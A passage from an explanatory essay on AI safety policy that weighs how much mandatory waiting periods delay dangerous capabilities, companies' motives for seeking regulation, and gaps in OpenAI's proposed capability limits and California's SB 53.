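A delay that costs a company a lot of money may also do little to make anyone else safer. Using a model, Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait for every new AI model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they are a reason to judge a promise by how much it delays the danger rather than by how much revenue the company gives up.

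The companies have other motives for asking for rules. Karpf points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and a leader clearly benefits if everyone keeps their current position. The Next Web reported that Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, complained that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. The companies' requests are still useful evidence about self-binding, because a company that expected its own framework to be enough would have less reason to ask for a law that could block its releases.

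A slower pace is also much easier to support than to define. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, so its supporters and opponents often argue about different things. A waiting period is one of the clearer proposals, because an inspector could check a date more easily than a company's judgment that its risks are acceptable. But someone would still have to decide which models were capable enough to trigger the wait.

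On November 30, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In the proposal, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, credit competition with driving progress but argue for limits on superintelligence. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

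SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework but lets it write a weak one. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would stop Birch from setting an easier threshold than Alder's, but Constantin reports that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had told the Guardian in August that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a built-in way to pause. Such a law could provide the missing enforcement, but only if Congress gave someone the power to decide when a pause should begin.
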